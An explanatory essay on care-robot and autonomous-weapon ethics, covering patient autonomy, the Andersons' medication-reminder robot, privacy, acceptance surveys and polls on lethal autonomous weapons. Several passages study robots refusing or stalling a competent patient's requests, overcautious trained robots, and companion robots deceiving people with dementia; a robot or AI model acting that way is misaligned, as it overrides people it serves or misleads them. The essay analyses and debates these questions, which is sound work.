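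This seems right for a competent adult, but one of their conditions fits Emma badly. It requires a user who insists to accept liability for the result. That makes sense for a passenger who orders a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn, since the police can fine him. But Emma would be accepting liability for damage to her own liver, which she would suffer whether or not she accepted liability.

### Capacity, promises and purchase

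Capacity depends on the decision and the moment. Emma may understand her choice at ten in the morning but not after her fifth drink. Many older people are also neither fully able nor severely impaired. According to Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, mild cognitive impairment, a greater decline than normal ageing explains, affects nearly 22% of Americans aged 65 and over. Someone with this condition may forget to take her tablets but still be able to decide to refuse them.

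A robot should not judge whether a patient lacks the capacity to make decisions. It might mistake deafness or a regional accent for confusion, and its owner might benefit from that mistake. If a doctor has found that the patient cannot make a certain kind of decision, the robot can follow a plan made for her benefit, but the plan should cover only that kind of decision. For example, a man who can't manage his insulin can still choose what to eat for lunch, within the limits of his diet, and when to eat it.

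Emma could also give instructions in advance. One morning, while sober, she might tell the robot to refuse her alcohol after six in the evening, whatever she says then. If the robot refuses her that night, it is still following her earlier instruction. Philosophers compare such arrangements to that of Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

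However, Emma may simply have changed her mind. If she can cancel the arrangement instantly, it will fail when she craves a drink, but if she can never cancel it, her earlier decision will bind her permanently. She could set it up to require a day's notice to cancel. A craving will often pass in that time, while a considered change of mind should last. The arrangement would also need an exception for withdrawal symptoms, and it should expire unless she renews it.

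Ownership gives a weaker claim than ORI's respondents seem to have thought. A hospital may decide that its machines won't deliver alcohol, just as it may forbid smoking in its buildings. But buying a robot does not give a hospital authority over what Emma does in her own home. The owner should state any limits before she accepts the robot, and she should be free to send it back and get help another way. If she has no other help, her acceptance means much less. ORI also named insurance companies as possible owners, and an insurer that pays Jack's hospital bills has its own reasons to control his diet.

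### Between obeying and refusing

The robot can also try to persuade Emma, make her wait, or tell her doctor. Asking her a single question, such as whether she remembers what she decided that morning, leaves the choice to her and hardly burdens her, but asking it twenty times is a way of refusing. A ten-minute delay might let a craving pass, but repeatedly extending it is also a way of refusing, because a patient who can't fetch her own drink can't shorten the wait.

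*Never say never* (2026) tested a conversational agent that urged a reluctant patient to attend physiotherapy, in dialogues that varied what the agent knew. The agent stopped urging whenever the patient reported flu-like symptoms. When the patient said he was "still not up for physiotherapy", it usually asked why. It strongly recommended going in four scenarios and offered alternatives in four others. The researchers judged its conduct responsible overall. Its inconsistency is still a concern, because how it treats a patient who has said no twice should not depend on what it happens to know about him.

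How a robot refuses also affects whether people trust it. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, gave 54 people, most of them young, written scenes in which a robot received an unsafe order. In one, a supervisor tells it to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot obeys, says it is worried that someone could get hurt, or declines and offers to fetch a trolley. Participants rated offering an alternative as the safest and most trustworthy response, and expressing worry as the most empathic.

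Kuzmenko and Shvai then trained simulated robots to choose among obeying, refusing in several ways, asking for clarification and proposing something safer. The most reliable safeguard removed obedience from the robot's options whenever the estimated risk was high, which eliminated unsafe compliance. Penalising violations during training made the robots overcautious. The simulation's results about trust are weaker evidence, because the simulated people's trust followed equations fitted to the earlier ratings.

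These findings may not apply to Emma. An overloaded crate can fall on somebody else, and a trolley still moves it, as the supervisor wanted. If Emma asks for vodka and the robot offers apple juice, she may feel patronised.

Sometimes obeying the patient means disobeying a doctor. Laakasuo and colleagues described a doctor who orders a human or robot nurse to medicate an unwilling patient by force. Across four experiments with 2,150 participants, people were more accepting of a nurse, human or robot, who respected the patient's refusal. If the nurse did use force, they accepted it more readily from a human than from a robot. These results held whether or not the patient survived, and however competent the robot seemed. Many of ORI's respondents wanted a robot to withhold something on a doctor's advice, but they might not accept one that forces something on a patient.

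### A robot that reminds people to take their medicine

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built a robot that had to decide when to stop accepting a patient's refusal. They described it in *Robot Be Good*, a 2010 article in Scientific American, and believed it was the first robot to choose its actions using an ethical principle. The method grew out of a computer adviser for health workers, which *MedEthEx* had presented earlier.

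The Andersons' robot reminds a patient to take a medicine and can notify an overseer, usually a doctor, if the patient does not comply. The Andersons assumed that the patient is a competent adult. The robot has three duties: to prevent harm, to do the patient good, and to respect the patient's autonomy. Philosophers call these *prima facie* duties, meaning that each normally binds us but can give way to another. The robot therefore needs a principle for deciding which duty gives way.

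The Andersons had a learning program derive this general principle from sample cases in which ethicists agreed on the right action. In each case, every possible action has a score for each duty, positive if it satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. The program compares two actions by subtracting one set of scores from the other.

In an invented example, a patient refuses a vitamin pill, and each possible response is scored from −2 to +2 for preventing harm, doing good and respecting her autonomy. Challenging her refusal scores 0, +1 and −1, while accepting it scores 0, −1 and +1. Subtracting the second set of scores from the first gives differences of 0, +2 and −2. The table gives the differences for this case and two others.

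| Medicine refused (invented data) | Prevent harm | Do good | Respect autonomy | Ethicists' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin pill | 0 | +2 | −2 | Accept the refusal |
| Antibiotic for a serious infection | +2 | +2 | −2 | Challenge it |
| Drug that would let her walk again | 0 | +4 | −2 | Challenge it |

The program starts with a principle so general that it permits every action. It then raises the minimum difference required on each duty until the principle no longer permits any action that the ethicists rejected. If this also excludes an action they approved, the program adds an alternative condition that permits it. From these three cases, it learns to challenge a refusal if the difference is at least 1 for preventing harm *or* at least 3 for doing good.

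The principle that the Andersons' program learned has the same form. Under it, the robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting that decision would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare.

They installed this principle on Nao, a small humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran. Nao could walk to the patient, bring the medicine, talk to her and e-mail the overseer. The overseer first entered the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, how long that harm would take to occur, the greatest benefit of taking it, and how soon that benefit would be lost. Nao used these figures to update its scores as time passed.

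Suppose the patient refuses a heart tablet at noon, and the doctor's figures imply that missing it does no harm for three hours. Until three o'clock the differences are the same as for the vitamin pill, so under the invented principle Nao leaves her alone. After that, accepting her refusal scores −1 for preventing harm while challenging it still scores 0. The difference is now 1, so Nao reminds her again. It e-mails the doctor only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

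Under this principle, even slight harm outweighs a competent patient's refusal. This is acceptable largely because Nao can only remind the patient and send an e-mail. The same principle would be alarming in a robot that could lock her door or withhold her dinner, so designers should not copy it into a more capable robot without changing it.

The doctor also has a lot of influence. If a cautious doctor overestimates the harm, Nao will nag sooner, and the patient cannot enter her own figures.

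### More duties, different scores

A later eldercare robot had seven duties and six possible actions. Anderson and Anderson (2017) scored the actions for one situation in which the robot should deliver a reminder. The table leaves out the three duties on which every action scored 0 and adds a simple total.

| Action | Honour commitments | Maintain readiness | Do good | Respect autonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
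| Charge the battery | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Remind the patient | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Engage the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Warn the patient | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Notify the overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

Charging, reminding and looking for a task have the same total score, but the robot chooses reminding based on its principle. Compared with charging, reminding is 2 points better on commitments and 2 points worse on readiness, so in this situation keeping a commitment outweighs keeping the battery full.

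A designer could break this tie by giving commitments a greater weight, but the Andersons had proved in earlier work that fixed weights cannot capture every relationship between duties. Another advantage of their principles is that people can trace each clause back to the cases that produced it. A patient who asked why the robot keeps reminding her could get an answer based on those cases and dispute it.

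Reminding a patient to take her medicine scores −1 for doing good. The designers apparently counted the reminder as keeping a commitment, and counted only finding the patient something she wanted as doing good. Other designers could reasonably have scored the reminder +1 on both duties. The robot would still have reminded her, but in a closer case a different score could change what it does.

### Do the experts agree?

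*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that starts with no duties and helps ethicists find them as they judge cases. If two cases have identical scores but the ethicists judge them differently, the program reports a contradiction. The ethicists must then find a duty that distinguishes the cases, score an existing duty more finely, or change one of their judgements.

This would be a useful exercise for ORI's respondents. Someone who would let Emma's own robot bring her a drink, but not a robot owned by her doctor, would have to explain the difference. They might think there is a duty to honour the owner's purpose, or they might only be guessing that Emma had agreed to treatment if the robot was her doctor's.

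The Andersons tested GenEth's principles by giving five ethicists 28 questions about medication reminders, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. One of them worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that ethicist's answers, the figure is 95 of 112, or 85%. There was no question on which a majority disagreed with the program.

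The result is encouraging, but about 60% of the questions were cases the program had learned from, and its design ensures that it gets those "right". On these questions, the test mainly showed that other ethicists shared the judgements behind the principle. The test also supplied the facts, whereas a robot in a real bedroom has to work out whether a patient is refusing her tablets or has fallen asleep.

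The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should accept a patient's decision about treatment or try again to change her mind. Emma and Jack pose a similar problem. The Andersons replied that treatment decisions are so sensitive that people are less likely to leave them to a machine, and held that machines should not decide where ethicists genuinely disagree.

That is a sensible limit, but it doesn't settle what Emma's robot should do when she asks for a drink. If the robot waits for the experts before acting, she gets no drink, just as if it had refused. For a competent adult in her own home, the better default is probably to ask one question and then comply, unless the drink would be immediately dangerous or she has instructed it otherwise.

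Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) expected people to agree more easily on how machines ought to treat us than on how we ought to treat one another. ORI's poll gives some reason to doubt this, at least among the public. Agreement among ethicists would not entirely settle the question, because they usually don't have to live with the robot.

The choice of duties is also disputed. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues that a properly programmed machine may need only one duty, to "satisfice expected welfare", which means to bring about a good enough result rather than the best possible one. In the Andersons' medication case, this single duty gives the same verdict as their three. It would help less with Emma, because people who disagree about her drink also disagree about whether getting her own way is part of her welfare.

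### What the robot may record, and whom it may tell

Neither the three duties nor the seven include privacy. Nao's e-mail to the doctor counts against autonomy, but it would score the same if it went to the patient's daughter or landlord.

Robohub's *Survey* (2016), by Dieter Vanderelst and Jurgen Willems, introduced Annie, an elderly woman who lives at home and one day refuses her prescribed medicine. It asked how far her robot may go against her privacy and autonomy for the sake of her health.

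The researchers later put the scenario to paid American respondents online and kept 223 of the answers. They varied the illness that Annie would develop without the medicine and offered 12 things the robot could do. Respondents agreed that it could repeat its request and that it must never physically restrain her. For the three worst illnesses, they also agreed that it could record her refusal and tell a doctor or someone she trusts. For milder illnesses, they did not agree even on the smaller intrusions. On about half the combinations of illness and action, more than 75% gave the same answer.

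A robot maker could use these answers to rule some things out, but a quarter of respondents may have disagreed with an "agreed" rule. Half of the respondents were 34 or younger, so probably few had been in Annie's position. The worst illnesses included acute schizophrenia and severe depression, which can affect a person's capacity to make decisions, so respondents may have accepted a call to the doctor because Annie would suffer badly, or because they thought she might soon be unable to decide for herself.

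Jenkins and Draper (2015) asked whether such a robot is an extension of the health professionals or a companion that may legitimately withhold information from them. They also pointed out that a robot can police the carers as well as the patient. A recording of Annie refusing a tablet may also show a care worker shouting at her, and she might want somebody to see that.

A care robot may need to share different information with different people. In *What should a robot disclose about me?* (2023), participants chose how much a robot should reveal about its owner to help people get along. Their answers depended on both the information and the owner's relationship with the listener. Annie might want her sister to know that she is lonely but not that she takes antidepressants. Her doctor needs to know about the antidepressants but perhaps not about a quarrel with her sister.

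The robot should also limit what it records, because stored data can leak. It may need a camera to find Emma's glass, but it doesn't need to keep the video. To help her doctor plan a gradual reduction in her drinking, it could store the number of drinks each day and delete the rest. It should also tell her beforehand what it will report and to whom, except perhaps in an emergency. If she finds out afterwards that it has been counting her drinks for her insurer, she will probably get a neighbour to bring the bottles, and neither the robot nor her doctor will have an accurate count.

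## Which parts of care do patients and carers want robots to take over?

Emma's robot cooks, fetches, watches and reports, and she might welcome some of these jobs and refuse others. A survey about "care robots" in general can't show which. It helps to ask separately about physical work such as lifting, about monitoring for falls or missed tablets, about company, and about judgements on a person's treatment or freedom.

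### Chores and lifting

*Robotic Technology in the Care of Older Persons* (Wangmo, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports a telephone survey of 1,211 adults in Switzerland, chosen at random in 2023. Their answers were weighted to match the adult population. Respondents rated four uses of robots from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 5 (very acceptable).

| A robot that... | All adults | Aged 18–39 | Aged 65 and over | Family carers | Not carers |
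|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| connects an older person with family | 3.52 | 3.83 | 2.89 | 3.34 | 3.63 |
| gives information, such as the news | 3.28 | 3.59 | 2.83 | 3.14 | 3.37 |
| does household chores | 3.21 | 3.63 | 2.63 | 2.94 | 3.38 |
| listens and talks | 2.61 | 2.72 | 2.31 | 2.46 | 2.70 |

Every group ranked conversation last. Older people and family carers, the groups most directly affected, were less enthusiastic than everyone else about all four uses. Age may explain some of the carers' caution, if they are older on average.

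People's acceptance of a robot depended mostly on whether they thought it would reduce the stress of caring. Fear of robots, and of robots replacing human care, seemed to matter very little. But the researchers added fear to their statistical model last, so it could explain only the variation in acceptance that the other factors had not. Also, saying that a robot is useful for everyday tasks is close to saying that one accepts it.

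Health workers were more positive. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) showed 298 of them videos of robots that deliver supplies, help patients into bed, measure vital signs, or help people walk. On a scale of 1 to 7, the US group's overall ratings ranged from 5.46 for the lifting robot to 6.07 for the walking aid. The group from Mexico and Chile gave these two robots 6.10 and 6.59. In their comments, participants hoped for lighter workloads and worried about reliability, human oversight and jobs.

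The Latin American group liked the robots more than the Americans did but was less likely to expect to use one, with average scores of 3.5 to 3.8 against 4.3 to 4.9. The questions were about the next year or two, so the answers may reflect what people think their hospitals can afford. The participants had also only watched videos of the robots, and would probably like a lifting robot less after having to move it round a ward.

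Patients and carers don't always want a robot to do the same tasks. *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) describes a robotic arm that disabled people steer with their eyes. The users most often wanted it for eating and drinking, and also mentioned scratching an itch and putting on make-up. Relatives and medical professionals mentioned eating too, but added making the bed, preventing thrombosis and writing up records. They answered before seeing the arm, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a hospital that asked only its staff might buy a robot that doesn't do some of the things patients want, such as scratching an itch.

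### Washing, dressing and using the toilet

Most people who imagine a care robot do not want it to wash them. *Generational Differences in the Acceptance of Care Robots Among Portuguese Adults* (Tavares de Carvalho, Raimundo and Piçarra, 2026) questioned 217 adults, mostly around Lisbon. They generally accepted help with shopping, cooking and cleaning, but all generations were reluctant about intimate care. In *User requirements for an emotion-intelligent autonomous care robot in long-term care*, a resident in the dementia setting did not want a robot touching her and explained, "I have lovely ladies who help me wash and shower."

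Some people see advantages in being cared for by a robot. An older woman in *Does Humanness Matter?* would rather have a robot bathe her than a succession of different carers, because she was uncomfortable with so many people seeing her in such a vulnerable state. In *Informing existing technology acceptance models*, some older people, relatives and professionals also thought a robot might cause less shame. Members of the public interviewed for *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and robots in healthcare in the general population* said a robot would not lose its temper.

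People seem more open to robot care when they already need help. *Comparison of assistance preferences of older adults with different functional dependence levels* found that independent older people preferred a human for all seven personal care tasks. Those who already depended on help had a weaker preference for humans, or preferred a robot, for shaving, bathing, dressing, walking and brushing their teeth. *The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots* reports the same general pattern in its title.

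People who depend on care compare a robot with the help they actually get, rather than with the kind, unhurried nurse that healthy people probably have in mind. This is a good reason to give their answers more weight. But if a person's choice is between a robot and lying in a wet bed for half an hour, her answer is also evidence that the home has too few staff.

A robot that washes people would have to notice when it is hurting them. In *Towards human-centered AI and robotics to reduce hospital falls*, participants designed technology to help patients use the toilet, and all of their designs kept the nurse. Several participants worried that a robot would not understand a patient who said "ow", though one thought some patients might want the privacy of using the toilet without a nurse present.

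Relatives disagree as well. Most of the carers in *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care* strongly objected to robots whatever the task, because they saw care as a family duty. In *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies*, adults without siblings who looked after their parents from far away hoped that machines would eventually meet more of their parents' health needs. A son's opinion of a bathing robot may depend on whether he or a stranger would otherwise bathe his parent.

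### Monitoring people and judging them

In *Robotic support for older adults with cognitive and mobility impairments*, the older adults gave some of their highest ratings to safety monitoring, medication reminders and fetching things. The Portuguese study is inconsistent about medication. Its abstract lists managing medicines among the accepted tasks, but its results section reports that respondents generally disagreed with robots doing this.

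Agreeing to be monitored doesn't settle who sees the results. *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (2025) notes that older people and their adult children conflict over sharing home-monitoring data. For example, a daughter may want to know every time her mother stumbles, while her mother may fear that these reports will put her in a nursing home.

Few of these studies included direct questions about a robot that makes judgements. The long-term care study comes closest, because its health professionals were happy for a robot to write reports but said that interpreting them was their own job. In practice, the difference between reporting and judging can be small. Suppose a robot detects a man with dementia at the front door at two in the morning. It can record this, wake a carer, or lock the door. Recording is only monitoring, but locking the door requires the robot to judge that he should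 not go out, and he loses some of his freedom if it is wrong. Even waking a carer requires a rule about which of his walks count as dangerous. People who rate "safety monitoring" highly may have any of these three responses in mind.

### Company

Pepper is a talking humanoid robot about 1.2 metres tall. For *Navigating the discourse on the use of social robot Pepper* (2026), Wangmo, Sieber and colleagues interviewed 45 older people in Switzerland, whose average age was 87, as well as 31 relatives and 40 professional carers. Many in all three groups thought today's very old people were too old for Pepper, and expected the next generation to accept it more easily.

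Younger people may not be more willing to accept robots than older people. Younger adults in the Swiss telephone survey accepted robots more readily, but in the Portuguese study those aged 18 to 29 found robots scarier than the oldest group did, with an average score of 3.51 out of 5 compared with 2.27. Many of the young Portuguese were students whom the researchers had recruited from particular courses, so neither result is conclusive.

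People also seem keener on robot company for others than for themselves. One of the older Swiss participants, asked what they would do if given a Pepper robot, replied, "I would bring it to someone who has dementia." The Portuguese respondents generally did not want a robot for companionship, but they tended to agree that one could help lonely people. People with dementia and lonely people are among those researchers ask least about robots.

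People who refuse help from a device may later change their minds. One man told the Swiss interviewers that he had at first turned down every aid, including his stairlift, and later wished he had accepted much earlier. *A review of older adults’ acceptance of health monitoring tools*, however, describes a French study in which 11 older people used an assistive robot and still did not find it useful.

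### Deception, lost contact and lost control

Before he wrote about responsibility for killer robots, Robert Sparrow wrote about robots in care with Linda Sparrow, an aged care consultant. *In the hands of machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) imagines a home where robots wash, feed, watch and entertain the residents, who meet almost no one except each other and their visitors. The Sparrows thought this home a dystopia even though everything in it works.

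Their main complaints were that the residents have lost human contact, which for some may have consisted mostly of being washed and fed, and that their robot companions deceive them. If a woman is happy because she believes the robot is pleased to see her, her happiness depends on a false belief, since the robot feels no pleasure. *What Does a Meow Mean?* (2026) notes that some healthy older adults are uneasy about this kind of deception.

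One reply is that human carers deceive people too. When someone with dementia asks for a parent who died long ago, a carer may say the parent will come tomorrow. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (2023) discusses such "therapeutic lies" and whether robots should tell them. Another reply is that people can enjoy a robot seal without believing it is alive, just as they can enjoy a film they know is fiction.

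Both replies have limits. A good carer tailors her lie to one distressed person and can stop if it makes things worse, whereas a manufacturer builds the same friendly manner into every robot. The comparison with a film works only if the person knows what she is watching, and someone with advanced dementia may not.

Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argued that a robot's appearance can mislead people about what it understands, and that they may then trust it with work it cannot do, such as caring for vulnerable people. So a robot's appearance may be most dangerous when it misleads a patient's relatives. A daughter who thinks the robot understands her father may visit him less, even if he was never fooled.

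In earlier work, the Sharkeys also warned that robots could take away older people's privacy and liberty, treat them like children, and make them feel like objects that someone else moves around. But they thought that, with foresight and careful guidelines, robots could also make older people less dependent and give them more chances to meet others.

The worry about control applies more to some robots than to others. A robot that lifts a woman out of bed at 6.30 because that is the scheduled time handles her like an object, but one that lifts her whenever she asks may give her more control than a busy carer can.

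Whether residents lose human contact depends partly on what a care home does with the time a robot saves. If a robot delivers the laundry, residents gain when the carer uses that time to talk with them, but lose when the manager cuts a carer from the shift. Telepresence robots, which carry video calls, can create contact directly. *Living with a robot at home* describes a Canadian study in which relatives used them to visit residents. Staff said that some residents with dementia felt less lonely and agitated and cooperated better with their care.

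The Sparrows proposed testing the ethics of these robots through deliberation that includes older people. That is a fairer test than the philosophers' own reaction to an imaginary care home, but the participants need some real choice about how others care for them.

### Designing a lifting robot around care

Aimee van Wynsberghe, the critic of artificial moral agents, developed a method for bringing these concerns into design. van Wynsberghe (2012), in *Designing Robots for Care*, called it care-centred value-sensitive design. It treats care as a relationship between people, so a robot can complete a task perfectly and still make the care worse. KIVI's *Care Centered Value Sensitive Design*, a set of slides on the method, lists five components, which designers can work through in order for a lifting robot:

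1. *Context.* The robot will work in a nursing home. In a hospital or a private house, people might rank safety, speed and privacy differently.
2. *Practice.* The practice is lifting a resident out of bed. Besides moving his weight, the carer asks how he slept and may notice a new bruise.
3. *Actors.* These are the resident and a nurse. In a private house, his wife might be doing the lifting.
4. *Type of robot.* It may enhance what the nurse can do, assist her with part of the job, or replace her.
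5. *Moral elements.* The designers ask how four parts of good care, which come from the political theorist Joan Tronto, appear in the practice. They are attentiveness to a need, responsibility for meeting it, competence in doing so, and reciprocity, which here means that the person receiving care can respond and influence what happens.

The designers then compare the practice with and without each robot. The table shows this comparison for a motorised suit that a nurse wears and steers, and for a robot that lifts by itself.

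| | Suit worn by the nurse | Robot that lifts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | She can feel him tense and see the bruise | It detects only what its makers gave it sensors for |
| Responsibility | She decides when to lift and can answer for it | The maker, the home and whoever set the schedule share it |
| Competence | It spares her back, but she must put it on and use it well | It may lift steadily at any hour, but an unusual posture could defeat it |
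| Reciprocity | He can joke, complain or ask her to wait | He can give it only commands that it recognises |

The suit comes out better on most counts, but a resident who hates strangers holding him, or who waits 40 minutes every night for a nurse, may still prefer the robot that works alone. Designers who use the method must consider what he would lose, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give each loss. The care home could also use both machines, with a nurse in the suit lifting him in the morning and the robot on call at night.

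*A method for integrating ethics into the design of robots* proposes using the method throughout development, but designers can also use it to evaluate a finished machine. In *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, a Delft thesis on putting the method into practice, Landuyt (2026) still saw a disconnect between the technical logic of efficiency and what relationships of care require. Good design can't control staffing either. If lifting used to take two nurses and the home now gives one nurse a lifting suit and twice as many residents, she will have no time to ask them how they slept.

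### Who takes part in the design

*Facilitating the Emergence of Assistive Robots to Support Frailty* (2025) describes workshops in which older adults and others judged robots that existed only in written scenarios. In all 14 workshops at one stage of the project, participants thought a robot must adapt to its user. Older people preferred to control robots by voice and wanted them to understand regional speech. Participants valued Toilittle, a robot for a task that embarrasses both carers and the people they help. They also said that a cleaning robot defeats its purpose if it needs regular cleaning itself.

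These comments changed a list of requirements rather than a machine. This is a good stage for changes because rewriting a scenario takes almost no work, but nobody in the workshops could find out what Toilittle was like to use.

People with dementia are the easiest group to leave out of this research. The Swiss telephone survey did not try to recruit them or people with hearing or communication difficulties. The Pepper interviews lasted between 46 and 189 minutes, which would exhaust many people with dementia. Relatives can speak for them, but relatives have their own interests, as the disputes over monitoring data show.

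Researchers need to adjust their methods to include people with dementia. In *Exploring robot-led activities between people living with dementia and family care partners*, pairs tried activities with a robot, and the researchers interviewed them right after each one, before they could forget it. The people with dementia also answered a questionnaire about their own daily abilities, and the researchers then checked the answers with their partners. Someone who can no longer answer questions can still push a robot away or reach for it, and designers can treat that as a sign of what the person wants.

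### What happened when care homes used robots

Wendy Moyle and colleagues filmed such reactions in a trial of Paro, the robot seal, published in 2017. The trial involved 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes, which the researchers randomly assigned to three groups. Residents in one group spent 15 minutes with Paro three times a week for ten weeks, those in another had a Paro with its robotic features switched off, and those in the third had their usual care.

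Residents looked at and talked to the working Paro seal more than the switched-off one. The films also showed more pleasure and less agitation with the working Paro than with usual care. But it did no better than the switched-off seal on mood and agitation, and a standard agitation questionnaire showed no difference between the groups. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having something soft to hold and someone who brings it. A review of 23 randomised trials of robot pets, cited in Wangmo and colleagues' paper on Pepper, found no clear effect on depressive symptoms in older adults.

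Trials of care robots measure the effects on residents, but the robots also affect staff. James Wright, an anthropologist, watched a Japanese care home try out Paro, Pepper and a lifting robot called Hug, and described the results in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023). Staff stopped using Hug after a few days because wheeling it from room to room took too long. When Pepper led exercises, a carer had to stand beside it, copying its movements and repeating its instructions. One resident became so attached to Paro that staff had to manage her distress. Carers also had to set up, clean, explain, supervise and put away the robots, which added to their work although the robots were meant to reduce it.

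What happened in one home may not happen elsewhere, and these robot models are now old. By 2026 China was putting more capable robots into care homes. Global Times' *How large is China's companion robot market?* describes a home in Shenzhen where robots play chess, lead tai chi, fold clothes and deliver things to residents' rooms. But many of the country's care robots still depend on advance programming or human supervision, especially for complex tasks, according to Exame's *China produz robôs humanoides em massa não só para fábricas* (2026).

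The most promising report is Chen's *Robôs cuidadores*, which describes a device with a bedpan-like attachment that detects waste, then cleans and dries a bedridden person. A carer in Shaanxi said she used to spend more than half the day cleaning up and changing sheets, and now has more time to talk to residents. Chen works for a Chinese state broadcaster and Global Times is a state newspaper, so both have reason to favour an industry that the government promotes. But the carer's account is plausible, because the device's main unit stays on the floor and, unlike Hug, does not have to be pushed from room to room. The device also does one of the intimate jobs that most people in surveys want to keep for humans.

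## What does the public say about autonomous weapons, and should it count?

The public can't try out an autonomous weapon the way a care home can try out a robot, so most of what we know about attitudes to these weapons comes from polls about machines that respondents have never seen. These polls may still matter more than polls about cars or care robots, because the laws of war refer to the public conscience.

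### The Martens Clause

The Martens Clause keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience" in cases that existing law does not cover. It is named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899. Several treaties contain a version of it, including the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions. One of those protocols requires states to check whether a new weapon would break international law, so a government buying autonomous weapons has an occasion to consider the clause.

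In *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance*, Millar and Moon, two members of ORI, argued that the clause gives the public a say in whether these weapons are permissible. They thought the public should also help settle what "meaningful human control" requires.

Lawyers disagree about what legal effect the Martens Clause has. On a modest reading, it means only that a weapon isn't lawful just because no treaty mentions it. On a stronger reading, a weapon can be unlawful because it offends the public conscience. A government that wants autonomous weapons could also argue that the rules on protecting civilians already cover these weapons, so the clause doesn't apply.

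Even on the stronger reading, a poll may not measure conscience. The word suggests a considered judgement that someone would stand by, whereas a pollster may get a ten-second answer from a person who had never thought about the question. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, who polled Americans about these weapons in 2013, thought that asking people for reasons in their own words revealed the public conscience more directly than counting answers. Defenders of polls can reply that without them, governments and campaigners will assert what the public conscience dictates and nobody will be able to check.

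The clause exists to protect people, so there is a case for giving public opposition to a weapon more weight than public support. If most of the world finds a weapon abhorrent, that is a reason to restrict it, but people do not lose their protection because most citizens of another country would gladly use the weapon on them.

### ORI's survey

The Open Roboethics initiative (ORI) had the Martens Clause in mind when it surveyed people in 2015. Its report, *The Ethics and Governance of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015), drew on 1,002 respondents from 54 countries, who could answer in any of 14 languages. The survey had six main questions, and ORI repeated its definitions of autonomous and remotely operated weapons with each one.

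- 71% would rather their own country used remotely operated weapons than autonomous ones in a war.
- 60% would rather be attacked by remotely operated weapons.
- 67% wanted all types of autonomous weapon banned internationally, and 14% wanted none banned.
- 56% said autonomous weapons should be neither developed nor used.

The other two questions asked for the main reasons on each side.

The 56% is probably a better measure of outright opposition than the 67%. The question about a ban supposed that states would ban certain types and asked which ones respondents felt most strongly about. The question about development and use offered two compromises, using the weapons only for defence or developing them but never using them, and 29% of respondents chose one of these. ORI also reported that 85% opposed offensive use, but this figure is the 56% plus the 29%, so it includes people who would accept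 the weapons in some form.

Respondents favored human control less when they imagined themselves as the target. Some may have expected a machine to be less cruel, and others may not have cared whether a human or a machine bombed them. A majority still preferred a human attacker. This fits the dignity argument, but people who expect machines to make more mistakes would give the same answer.

ORI asked all respondents for the main reason to develop and use autonomous weapons and the main reason not to, whatever their own view. It took the options from the earlier N-Reasons survey. Asked for the main reason in favour, 32% said there was no valid reason to prefer these weapons to remotely operated ones, and 18% chose protecting soldiers from physical harm. Lower cost, more ethical decisions than humans make, sparing soldiers psychological harm, and useful civilian technology each got between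 7% and 15%. Asked for the main reason against, 34% chose the view that humans should always make life-and-death decisions. Unclear responsibility, unreliable technology and the risk of the weapons falling into the wrong hands each got between 12% and 20%. Another 8% chose the risk that the weapons would kill more people than they saved, and 5% saw no valid reason to reject them.

The most popular reason for supporting autonomous weapons is that they keep soldiers out of danger. This reason is weak, because remotely operated weapons also do that, at least while the radio link works.

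As in ORI's car polls, respondents chose to take part, so the sample does not represent any country or the world. More than a third of respondents came from the United States (203) or Canada (167), and another 100 came from South Korea. Countries outside the top five averaged only eight or nine respondents each. The average age of respondents was 34. Of those who completed the survey, 11% had served in the armed forces and 44% had a relative who had, so respondents were not obviously hostile to the military. Given this sample, a press release from the University of British Columbia went too far when it announced that public opinion was against autonomous weapons.

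### Soldiers, researchers and policymakers

Arkin, who made the case for ethical weapons, had already surveyed some of the people who might build, order or use them. *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, by Moshkina and Arkin, reports an online survey, funded by the US Army, that closed in October 2007 with 430 usable responses. The table shows how many respondents found it acceptable for a human soldier, a robot controlled by a soldier, and an autonomous robot to take a human life within the laws of war, averaged over several kinds of operation. Some respondents belonged to more than one group.

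| Acceptable for... to kill (%) | Human soldier | Robot a soldier controls | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics researchers (234) | 65 | 54 | 31 |
| People with military experience (127) | 79 | 70 | 44 |
| People with policymaking experience (69) | 81 | 71 | 45 |
| General public (116) | 64 | 49 | 25 |

People with military or policymaking experience were the most willing to accept an autonomous robot, but they were also more willing to accept a human soldier killing someone. Acceptance fell by between 23 and 26 points in every group when control moved from the soldier to the robot. So they seem to have been more accepting of killing in war, but about as wary of autonomy as everybody else.

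The robot's task also mattered. Of all respondents, 85% accepted an autonomous robot for reconnaissance but only 30% for crowd control. If such a robot killed someone by mistake, 77% would hold senior officers significantly responsible, 71% the designer and 41% the robot. Most also thought using robots would make wars easier to start.

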